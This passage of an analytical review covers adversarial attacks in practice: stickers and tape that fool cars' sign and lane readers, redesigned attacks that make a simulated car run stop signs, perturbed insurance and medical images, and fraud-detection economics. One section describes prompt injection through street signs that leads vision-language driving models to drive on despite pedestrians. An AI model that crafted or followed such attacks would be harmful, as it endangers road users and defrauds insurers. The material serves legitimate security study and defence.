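The sticker experiments measured how often a classifier or detector misread a picture of a sign. Yan and Yin extend this directly to driving when they write that a maliciously modified traffic sign can mislead an automated vehicle's decision-making system. But on a real car, the software and the driver have several chances to recover from a misread picture before the car makes a dangerous move.

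### Between the camera and the brakes

A car's camera commonly takes about 20 pictures a second, and the detector can miss a sign in some of them without any effect, because a program called a tracker follows each object from one frame to the next. The tracker starts following a sign after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a run of misses. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, a software platform for self-driving cars, it starts after four detections and drops the sign after six misses. If a detector missed the sign in half of all frames at random, any given six frames would all be misses only about 1.6% of the time.

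Some cars remember a sign until they have driven past it. A car with a detailed map may know that a junction has a stop sign before the camera sees it. Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign. But they can detect a vehicle crossing the junction, so the car may brake even if it has missed the stop sign. In many cars the sign reader only shows a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver decides how to respond.

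We therefore can't use a high detector error rate to predict how often the car's display will be wrong, or a wrong display to predict whether the car will do anything dangerous.

### A false lane and a strip of tape

By 2019, researchers had tested some attacks on a moving production car. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla running software version 2018.6.1. The lab attacked lane markings, not signs. It had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so it could feed altered images to the lane detector and read the output before trying anything on a road.

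Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around the line did remove it from the car's display, but the lab expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. It concluded that the lane detector was robust against this kind of attack, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

The lab then tested whether a detector that can detect such poor lines would also detect a few marks as a line. It put small stickers on the road at a junction, and the self-steering car detected them as a lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab blamed the car's reliance on cameras alone, since a system that recognised that the false lane led into oncoming traffic could have ignored it.

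Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla thereby conceded the car's error and relied on an attentive driver to correct it, which would not help a car without one.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no access to its model. The paper calls this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

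The best-known test came from the security company McAfee in 2020. Its researchers had spent 18 months on sign attacks, beginning with stickers that made a webcam classifier read a stop sign as "added lane". They switched to speed-limit signs because cars did not yet brake in response to stop signs. They tested the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Four stickers, developed against the researchers' own classifier, made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85. They then removed stickers one by one and found that a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, on the digit 3 still made the car read 85.

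On these cars, cruise control could take its target speed from the sign reader. When the driver engaged it by double-tapping the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. McAfee thought only the first version of the feature did this. Fortune (2020) reported that no one was hurt in the test and that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, which read the sign correctly in very limited testing. Newer Teslas did not appear to read speed-limit signs at the time. But many cars still had the older cameras, and neither company had announced plans to fix them.

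The tape has little to do with the search methods used to design the stickers. It makes a 3 look more like an 8, so it could confuse any program that reads digits by their shape. It counts as an adversarial example under the broad definition, but we can learn little from it about how cars respond to computed patterns.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang and colleagues studied commercial sign readers to learn whether published attacks work on popular cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they had tested. One of the four could read only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both.

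Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked on physical signs against models other than the ones used to build them. The attacks came from Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None had publicly released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three. Two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of the original success rates and the third did considerably better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results below.

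The researchers built each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They tested all 30 combinations of five car-and-sign pairings, three attacks and two detectors. They ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at the site's speed limit of 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it: before passing a stop sign, or on passing a speed-limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

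| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper (%) | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6 | 2 of 30 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and no attack stopped that car from reading the 25 mph sign. The attack with the best published record had previously worked on one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on every car in this test.

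Three runs are few, and all took place in similar bright light. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, which never varied, and that the light would have changed during a longer test. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the US cars sold in 2023 with sign recognition. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although Wang and colleagues tested only one model from each of four brands, and because it assumes that a brand uses the same sign reader in all its models.

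The 6.67% figure measures how well ready-made attacks work on cars they weren't designed for. An attacker who owned the target car could keep adjusting the sign until something worked, as McAfee did.

### Signs the car remembers

To find out why most of the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign every time. For instance, a new speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot. Ordinary tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars seemed to store the sign and its position and delete it only after passing that position, however long that took. The fourth car, which recognized only stop signs, did not retain them.

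A simple calculation shows how much this memory favours appearing attacks over hiding ones. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m moments, each long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and an attack works at each moment with probability p. If the moments are independent, the chances of fooling the car are

hiding: p^m  
appearing: 1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, it works at all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An appearing attack with the same odds has to work only once, so it fails in one of every ten billion approaches. With five moments and a 50% chance at each, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%.

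Real moments, like the frames of a video, are not independent. If an attack worked either throughout the approach or not at all, a 90% chance of success at each moment would mean a 90% chance over the whole approach for both goals. In the ten-moment example, the true figure for hiding is probably between 35% and 90%.

Memory also makes the average success rate over frames a poor measure of whether an attack fools a car. Suppose stickers always hide a sign in the far half of the approach and never in the near half. The average success rate is 50%, but a car with a memory detects the sign on every approach. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks to account for memory, for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and attackers who knew the detector. The rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for the stickers from Eykholt and colleagues, from 87.1% to 45.1% for the attack from Zhao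 and colleagues, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the third attack. Against six detectors that the attackers had not used, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack succeeded much more often than their hiding attack, at 87.6% against a known detector and 64.2% against the unfamiliar ones.

Wang and colleagues see the drop to 12.6% as evidence that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on real cars. Their tests on the cars fit this explanation poorly, because the car without a memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the only car that any attack fooled had a memory. The cars' models probably differ from the public detectors in ways that affect the success rate as much as memory does, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

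The low test speed also made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a car can read a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to memorise it, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second. At 5 mph the approach takes about 18 seconds, so the attack would hide the sign throughout only 15% of approaches. At 30 mph the approach takes about three seconds, and the attack would succeed on 73% of them.

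Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, even though their analysis suggests that these are the greater danger. They also did not test the most familiar scenario, in which the car reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They note that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it doesn't, an attacker would need to fool the car at the greatest distance from which it reads the sign.

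### Running a stop sign in a simulator

The tests on the car-park roof measured what the car displayed, not how it drove. The same research group had studied driving two years earlier in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They printed full-size altered stop signs, filmed them from a car's usual path at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance. A simulator then deleted the virtual car's stop-sign detections at the same rates, and a tracker, a route planner and ordinary speed and steering controllers decided what the car did.

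The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The most successful attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances, but the virtual car never ran the stop sign.

Much of the 71.2% came from distances at which the stickers made no difference. The test's detector, YOLO v2, could not find even an ordinary stop sign more than 20 metres away, but the average included every miss at those distances as a success for the attack. Within 20 metres, the stickers hid the sign between 10% and 65% of the time, depending on the distance. From 10 to 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

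Against the other detectors, the attacks did not work at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the virtual car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLO v3 greatly reduced detection beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore picked up the sign in time for the car to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work at distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop. They also corrected the mix of image sizes. Earlier attackers had developed their attacks using small and large images of the sign equally often, but a car moving at a steady speed takes far more pictures of the sign while it is distant and small. The number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so it is about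 40 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is about 80 pixels wide. The table shows how often, in per cent, the virtual car ran the stop sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
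| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

The attack reached the 10% in the table only after a further adjustment. Faster cars are easier to fool because they need more room to stop, so the attack can concentrate on greater distances, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. Gentle braking has the same effect. At 35 mph, when the virtual car slowed at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, even the original attack on YOLO v5 made it run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with another driving platform's.

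The original attacks therefore failed partly because of their design, which an attacker can correct. But the redesigned attacks were made with full knowledge of the detector, and the virtual car's tracker soon dropped signs that went undetected, while three of the four commercial cars had a lasting memory of signs. The virtual car was probably an easier target than a car on sale. However, the simulation deleted detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses tend to come in runs, and long runs make a tracker drop a sign. That simplification may have made the virtual car harder to fool.

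### Signs that give orders

Newer experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. These models can describe the scene, reason about it and write out what the car should do next. They can also read text in view, so an attacker can try to give them instructions through that text.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a driving system that works through a chain of questions about the scene. In one picture, pedestrians were crossing the road while someone held up a sign reading "Go Onward". DriveLM correctly decided to stop, and did so again when the sign read "Proceed". When the attackers kept the word "Proceed" but changed the sign's colours, DriveLM decided to drive on.

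Their method searches for both the wording and the appearance of a sign, using many pictures of a scene so that the sign also works in views the attacker has not seen. The attacker can query the model and knows the instructions its developers gave it, but does not know its weights. In the best cases, the signs misled DriveLM 81.8% of the time and a real robotic vehicle at least 87% of the time. The failed signs above show that displaying a command is not enough to mislead a model.

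Most of the team works at UC Santa Cruz, which calls the method environmental indirect prompt injection (2026). Prompt injection means slipping instructions into material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or, in this case, a sign on the street. People can read the sign too, but they are not fooled because they know a stranger's placard has no authority over traffic.

Developers cannot solve the problem by making the model ignore all writing, because it must obey some signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a model on edited photos of real streets. The model was told to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. It stopped when it used the paper's proposed defence, which checks a sign's text against the rest of the scene. Such a defence must distinguish genuine signs from misleading ones, which is harder than reading them.

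Markings on the road can mislead these systems too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested LMDrive, another driving system with a vision-language model, in a simulator with misleading patterns on the road surface. LMDrive failed in 77.5% of runs with the patterns and 11.25% without them, and in one case the car crashed. The test used eight scenes with five runs each and started the car only 5 to 10 metres before the pattern, which left it little time to recover. This test measured what the car did, unlike the attacks on individual detectors. However, none of the three studies used a car on sale, so their success rates may not apply to cars on the road.

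### Crashes and incident records

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes a report on stop-sign stickers, but the report describes no accident. It is a copy of IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), a news story about the laboratory study by Eykholt and colleagues. According to the story, the classifiers in self-driving cars would probably be more robust than the one in the study, and cars could combine camera images with the GPS positions of signs.

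None of the tests described above reports a public-road crash traced to an altered sign or lane marking. Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's statement that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research, and McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time". Both statements are more than six years old, and Tesla had an interest in the matter. None of the studies included a search of crash reports or robotaxi operators' records, so they cannot rule out such a crash as of late 2026.

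Such an attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because stickers and graffiti are common on ordinary signs and software misses some unaltered signs. To show that stickers caused an error, an investigator would need the car's recordings and have to test whether the same software read the sign correctly without the stickers.

Robotaxis need separate tests. The four cars on the car-park roof were consumer models, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the cars used anything but a camera to read signs. A robotaxi may also have lidar and detailed maps to rely on, but it has no driver to notice if it misses a stop sign.

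## Doctored photos and insurance claims

A claimant who alters a photo of a damaged car sends the insurer the finished file, while an attacker who alters a road sign has to fool a moving camera. Insurers pay for damage to cars and homes on the basis of such photos, and image generators can now fabricate them, as the law firm Debevoise pointed out in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026).

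### From a phone to a payout

Li, Shen and Dong (2018) describe quick car insurance claims in *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence*. The customer uploads a close-up of the damage and a wider picture that shows the whole car and its number plate. Staff or software then settle the claim, while claims above a certain value go to a person. Their system first searches the pictures from earlier claims for the same damage and refers suspicious cases to a human.

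An insurer may use one program to estimate the damage from the photo, another to look for signs of fraud in the claim record, and a third to check whether the claimant has edited or reused the picture. People often make the final decision. Zurich (2025) announced a fraud platform that alerts claims handlers to suspicious activity. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, Allianz Partners has cut processing from days to minutes while people still make the decisions. Small claims probably get the least attention. The Turkish outlet Habertürk reports in *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı* ("Insurance fraud with artificial intelligence") that insurers there pay quickly for small damage based on photos, so fraudsters favour fake glass damage.

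### Three kinds of doctored photo

"Doctored damage photo" can mean three different things, and only two of them are adversarial examples.

| Kind of photo | What a person sees | Which program makes a mistake | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged evidence | Damage that never happened | None, if its task is to describe the picture | No |
| Perturbed true photo | The real damage | The damage model, which overstates it | Yes |
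| Perturbed forgery | Damage that never happened | The forgery detector, which passes it | Yes, against the detector |

Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) gives examples of forged evidence from a British insurer's files. One claimant used Photoshop to add damage to the rear of a vehicle, and another used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. In *Insurance must prepare for a rise in deepfake AI fraud*, Zurich's head of fraud uses "shallowfakes" for pictures altered with editing software and "deepfakes" for pictures generated by AI. Either kind can deceive both a human adjuster and a damage model. Training the model to resist small perturbations would not help, because the forged picture does show damage.

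A claimant can perturb a true photo by photographing a real scratch and slightly changing each pixel value so that the model classifies the damage as a wrecked door. An adjuster who opened the file would still see a scratch. The altered photo is an adversarial example under both the narrow and the broad definition if the model assessed the original correctly.

In a perturbed forgery, the claimant edits a dent into the photo, then alters the file further until a program that looks for signs of editing accepts it. This counts as an adversarial example under the narrow definition only if the program caught the first version and the further change is small.

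A claimant can also lie with an unaltered photo. Admiral's list includes pictures of damaged luggage that a claimant had found on the internet.

### Which error pays

A claimant who perturbs a genuine photo needs the model to overestimate the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer pays 1,000 for light damage, 3,000 for moderate damage and 10,000 for severe damage, and that the photo shows moderate damage. The claimant gains 7,000 if the model classifies the altered photo as "severe" but loses 2,000 if the result is "light". An untargeted attack usually finds the nearest wrong class, which may well be "light", so the claimant needs a targeted loss that raises the score for "severe". If the model estimates a repair cost instead, the attack has to raise that estimate.

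The claimant has a large advantage over someone who puts stickers on signs, because the changes don't have to survive printing or a change of view. A limit of a few brightness steps per pixel therefore describes this attack more realistically than it describes the sign attack. The insurer's system may still compress the file, which undid many of the multi-step attacks in tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

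Claimants also seldom know the insurer's model, and they can't send it hundreds of trial pictures, since each one would be a claim in their own name. That leaves a transfer attack, which is much less reliable when the attacker needs one particular label.

In *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023) propose this attack on car claims in a single sentence. They argue that a slightly altered photo could make an insurer start a reimbursement for much greater damage than occurred, and they compare this to the panda that a classifier labelled "gibbon". They did not test the attack on a car photo or a damage model. The panda is weak support because Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy knew everything about the classifier and would have counted any wrong label as a success.

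Luciano and colleagues also suggest that an altered satellite picture could make a model greatly underestimate the damage from a flood or tornado. That would hurt the policyholder, which again shows that the direction of the error matters.

### Medical images

The experiments closest to the insurance scenario use medical images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time. The classifiers were trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photos, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photos of moles. All three started from a ResNet-50 that others had trained on ImageNet.

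The attackers ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget of 0.02. They also tried a visible adversarial patch. As a control, they used a patch made from the image that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class. For the black-box tests, they built the attack on a separately trained network of the same design. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

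| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Small perturbation, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small perturbation, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

Each classifier has only two classes, so any error gives the opposite diagnosis. The accuracy figures combine healthy images classified as diseased with diseased images classified as healthy, but only the first kind of error helps a doctor bill for unnecessary treatment. Under the white-box attack, the classifiers got every image wrong, so both kinds of error occurred. For the black-box attack, the 37.9% accuracy on moles is not enough to work out how often the classifier called a benign mole malignant.

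The black-box attacker also had an easy task because the substitute model had the same design as the target. Finlayson and colleagues think such a match is realistic in medicine, where nearly all the best published systems were based on a few ImageNet networks.

One fraud scenario starts from a dermatologist in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary surgeries. To stop such fraud, an insurer could require a classifier to confirm from a photo that a mole needs removing. A dishonest dermatologist could then add a perturbation to the photo that makes the classifier agree. If they altered only photos of borderline moles, a human reviewer could hardly prove that the diagnosis was wrong. The insurer could also cheat by perturbing mildly positive retina photos so that fewer patients qualify for surgery.

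A dishonest doctor could more easily send a photo of another patient's melanoma than alter the patient's own. Finlayson and colleagues reply that pictures of retinas, chests and skin can identify a person almost as well as a fingerprint, so the insurer could compare a new picture with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation leaves those identifying features intact. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes an escalation in which fraudsters would first swap patients' pictures and turn to invisible changes only once insurers had learned to catch the swaps.

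This is the best argument for expecting small perturbations in insurance fraud, but it depends on an insurer letting a classifier approve treatment. When the *Science* article appeared, Samuel Finlayson wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that he had found no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals, and that this part of the work was explicitly hypothetical. He also thought doctors would hesitate to send obviously fake pictures, but many would be comfortable rotating a picture or choosing the most favourable of several. The resulting pictures can count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, even without pixel-level perturbations.

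*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023), the companion study to the paper by Luciano and colleagues, tests attacks on a mammogram classifier. The study used 116 mammograms, 64 with benign abnormalities and 52 with malignant ones, and added rotated copies to enlarge the training set. The classifier reached 97% accuracy on test images. Projected gradient descent and a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on many pictures, both made it label benign tumours as malignant. A patient could then claim a larger refund.

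Amerirad and colleagues found that stronger perturbations fooled the classifier more often but were easier for a trained person to notice. They used a small set of pictures and their own classifier, so the study shows that such an attack can work on a mammogram classifier, but not that it would get past an insurer. They write that insurers' checks are more likely to work when the picture comes with other medical data about the patient.

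They also report that the classifier was sometimes more "accurate" on attacked pictures than on the originals, meaning that it was more confident in one answer, as with the panda. A study of lung scans, *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning System*, also lists insurance fraud as a motive.

### Billing codes and claim records

Doctors were already shaping their claims to suit insurers' software. A US medical claim lists codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims to query. Some providers "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they provided. This is fraud, and the false code would also mislead a person.

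The *Science* article gives a less clear-cut case. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to use the metabolic syndrome code for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The codes on the claim are all true, but the doctor chose them to change the insurer's decision. If the patient deserves the treatment, the approval is arguably not a mistake, so whether the claim is an adversarial example depends on what the insurer should have decided.

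Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. They warned that software could automate the search for profitable combinations of codes.

Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, attacked two models that classify claims as fraudulent or legitimate. They used a public dataset of 1,000 records with 38 features. Despite the paper's title, the records appear to be car insurance claims, because the features include the severity of the incident and the size of the vehicle claim. One model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was a little over 80% accurate. The other, a neural network, was 75% accurate.

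The attack trains a second network, a generator, to turn random numbers into claim records. Training uses only the fraud model's output and rewards the generator when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeded 99% of the time against both models.

The method builds records from noise, although the abstract describes it as subtly modifying real records. A fraudster needs the model to accept a particular claim, for a particular car and a large enough amount, with documents that match. Pang and Li's reward depends only on the label, so a generated record could pass because it describes a cheap or implausible accident. The result shows that the two models accept many strange records, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily a real claimant could hide a fraud.

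### What auditing can deter

Whether a claimant cheats also depends on the chance of getting caught. Here is an invented example, using the 7,000 a claimant gains when an insurer pays for severe instead of moderate damage.

Suppose that the claimant sends a forged photo, and that it gets past the insurer's software 60% of the time. The insurer audits a share *a* of claims by sending an adjuster to look at the car. The adjuster finds that the damage in the photo doesn't exist, so the claimant gets nothing extra and faces a penalty of 10,000. The claimant's expected gain is

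(1 − a) × 0.6 × 7,000 − a × 10,000 = 4,200 − 14,200a.

Without audits, the fraud is worth 4,200 on average. It stops paying when a reaches 4,200 / 14,200, or about 30%.

Now suppose that the claimant sends a perturbed true photo with the same 60% chance of success. The adjuster finds exactly the damage that the photo shows. The software has overestimated it, but software makes ordinary mistakes too, so the insurer corrects the payment and has no reason to accuse anyone. The expected gain is now

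(1 − a) × 4,200,

which is still 2,940 at an audit rate of 30% and stays above zero until the insurer audits every claim. If investigators recognise one perturbation in ten and impose the penalty, the break-even rate is 4,200 / 5,200, or about 81%.

Auditing at random is also expensive. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year, an audit costs 200, and 1% of claimants would send a forgery. Auditing 30% of all claims costs 600,000 and prevents a loss of 420,000. If warning signs let the insurer find 30% of the forgeries by auditing only 5% of claims, it gets the same deterrent for 100,000. Amerirad and colleagues describe earlier work by Dionne and others showing that an insurer's best strategy is to investigate when certain indicators pass a threshold. A perturbed true photo may raise few warnings the first time, but a claimant who keeps using the trick will build up an unusual record.

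The insurer can also make tampering easier to prove. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, when they capture an image. If the fingerprint of the submitted file differs, someone has changed it. This method suits a hospital scanner better than a customer's own phone, unless the insurer's app takes the picture.

The calculation assumes that claimants weigh the penalty, and many may not. In Admiral's survey, 13% of people admitted inflating a claim, and only 19% said legal consequences would discourage them most.

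### What insurers have found

Insurers report a lot of fraud, and some report a steep rise, but they do not count doctored photos separately. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraud in 2025, 71% more than in 2024, and links the rise to exaggerated claims and better detection. Aviva (2026) reported £233 million, which for the first time includes the brands of Direct Line, bought in July 2025. Allianz UK prevented almost £174 million of fraud in 2025, a record (Insurance Age, *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record*). Zurich also detected a record amount, £109.3 million (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*), while Ecclesiastical uncovered £3 million, less than in 2024 (Insurance Age, *Ecclesiastical uncovers £3m of fraudulent claims, down on 2024*).

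| UK insurer | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | 2025 | £86.8 million | All detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims |
| Aviva | 2025 | £233 million | More than 18,400 suspect claims of all kinds |
| Allianz | 2025 | Nearly £174 million | Detected claims fraud; it also reports over 34,200 fraud cases, including a seller of fake policies |
| Zurich | 12 months to November 2026 | £109.3 million | 4,359 casualty, motor and property claims |
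| Ecclesiastical | 2025 | £3 million | Detected fraudulent claims, down from over £4 million |

Much of this money is unrelated to pictures of cars. Zurich (2025) attributed more than £61 million of an earlier £94.79 million total to casualty claims, which cover liability for matters such as injuries, and only £14.3 million to motor claims. At Aviva, more than seven in ten fraudulent claims concerned motor insurance, but these include inflated repair bills, hire-car costs and injuries. Aviva says that AI-generated images and manipulated documents support a growing number of claims, but does not give the number.

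OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, attributes Aviva's entire total of more than £230 million to fake scenes and documents made with AI, but Aviva's statement does not. TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* reports that AI is behind 20% of the fake claims in Zurich's analysis. This may misstate a different figure. Hughes's *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (2026) reports that Zurich's motor and casualty teams detected about 20% more fraud after the company introduced new analytics software.

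The one count of manipulated images is small. The founder of FraudFlow, which sells fraud detection to Turkish insurers, told Habertürk that the company had found 39 suspicious files with AI-altered pictures, together worth about 6.5 million lira. FraudFlow benefits if the problem looks serious, and the figure covers only what its software flagged.

Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* describes a case from Allianz in which someone copied a photo of a van from its owner's company page, added an AI-generated crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for repairs. Admiral received two pictures of the same damaged car with different number plates. Digital Trends' *AI images are now being abused to fake evidence*, citing the BBC, says the car was a Land Rover and that Admiral refused the claims before paying anything.

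All these pictures are forgeries meant to convince a person. Neither Admiral nor Aviva mentions a perturbation computed from a model's gradient, and the cases that Allianz and Zurich have publicised also involve visible changes. No insurer appears to have publicly reported a gradient-based attack. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because insurers count only the fraud they notice, and a genuine photo with a small perturbation would look like an honest claim that the software had misjudged. But a fraudster who can add a crack to a photo in seconds has little reason to attempt a harder attack.

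### Forgery detectors and honest claimants

Insurers look for signs of forgery in both the photo and the facts around it. Zurich's software compares claims with company records, credit data and a register of known fraudsters, and a perturbation in a photo changes none of these. Judging the photo alone is harder, and the actuarial firm Milliman says in *Generative AI-driven insurance fraud* that even highly trained experts struggle to identify images manipulated with AI. Australian insurers admitted their defences had not kept pace, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

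Few error rates for checks on claim photos are public. In 2018, Li, Shen and Dong tested their search for reused pictures on 92 cars with small damage. With one photo of each car as the new claim, the program ranked the right car first at most 56.5% of the time, and 19.6% of the time when it used the picture of the whole car without the close-up. The test did not cover edited photos. Admiral and Aviva publish the fraud they detect but not how often their checks miss a forgery or flag a genuine photo.

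Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest people, because most claims are honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 photos are forgeries, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photos. It flags 90 forgeries and 495 genuine photos, so about 85% of the flagged photos are genuine.

O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, is concerned that genuine footage is already being dismissed as AI-generated. An honest mistake can also look like fraud. National Law Review's *When Life Gives You Lemonade, Check the Receipts* describes a lawsuit by two people who suffered burglaries in 2024 and 2025. Their second set of claims included three designer handbags from the first. Their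 insurer, Lemonade, refused the claims and declared the cover under both policies void, but they say they had mixed up their paperwork. The complaint does not allege that AI made the decision, but a program that searches for reused documents would flag the same receipts.

An attack on a forgery detector makes this trade-off worse. The detector classifies photos as "edited" or "genuine", so a forger can lower its "edited" score with the same methods that work on other classifiers. *RAID* provides altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images against such attacks. The phishing pages in NIST's taxonomy suggest that forgers may not need gradients.

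If such changes cut the detector's catch rate in the invented example from 90% to 50%, the insurer could lower its threshold to catch more forgeries. Suppose this restores the catch rate to 90% but doubles the false alarm rate to 10%. The detector would again catch 90 forgeries, but it would flag 990 genuine photos instead of 495.

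## The security argument for studying small perturbations

Papers that defend classifiers against changes of 8/255 often begin with an example involving a road sign or fraud. *Adversarial Examples*, a textbook chapter, justifies the subject with three similar scenarios. In the first, a self-driving car crashes because someone has covered a stop sign with a picture. People see a slightly dirty stop sign, but the car's software classifies it as a no-parking sign. In the second, a spam email passes for an ordinary one. In the third, an airport scanner mistakes a knife for an umbrella.

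Authors seldom explain how such a story leads to a pixel budget. The argument needs five premises:

1. Someone gains when the model makes an error.
2. Altering the input is their best way to get that gain.
3. They have to keep the alteration small.
4. A limit on a norm, such as L-infinity or L0, describes how small.
5. A classifier that withstands every change within the limit would stop them.

If all five hold, higher robust accuracy makes the system safer. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that follow these rules but knew of no applied work that had used them to secure a real system.

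### Who gains from an error

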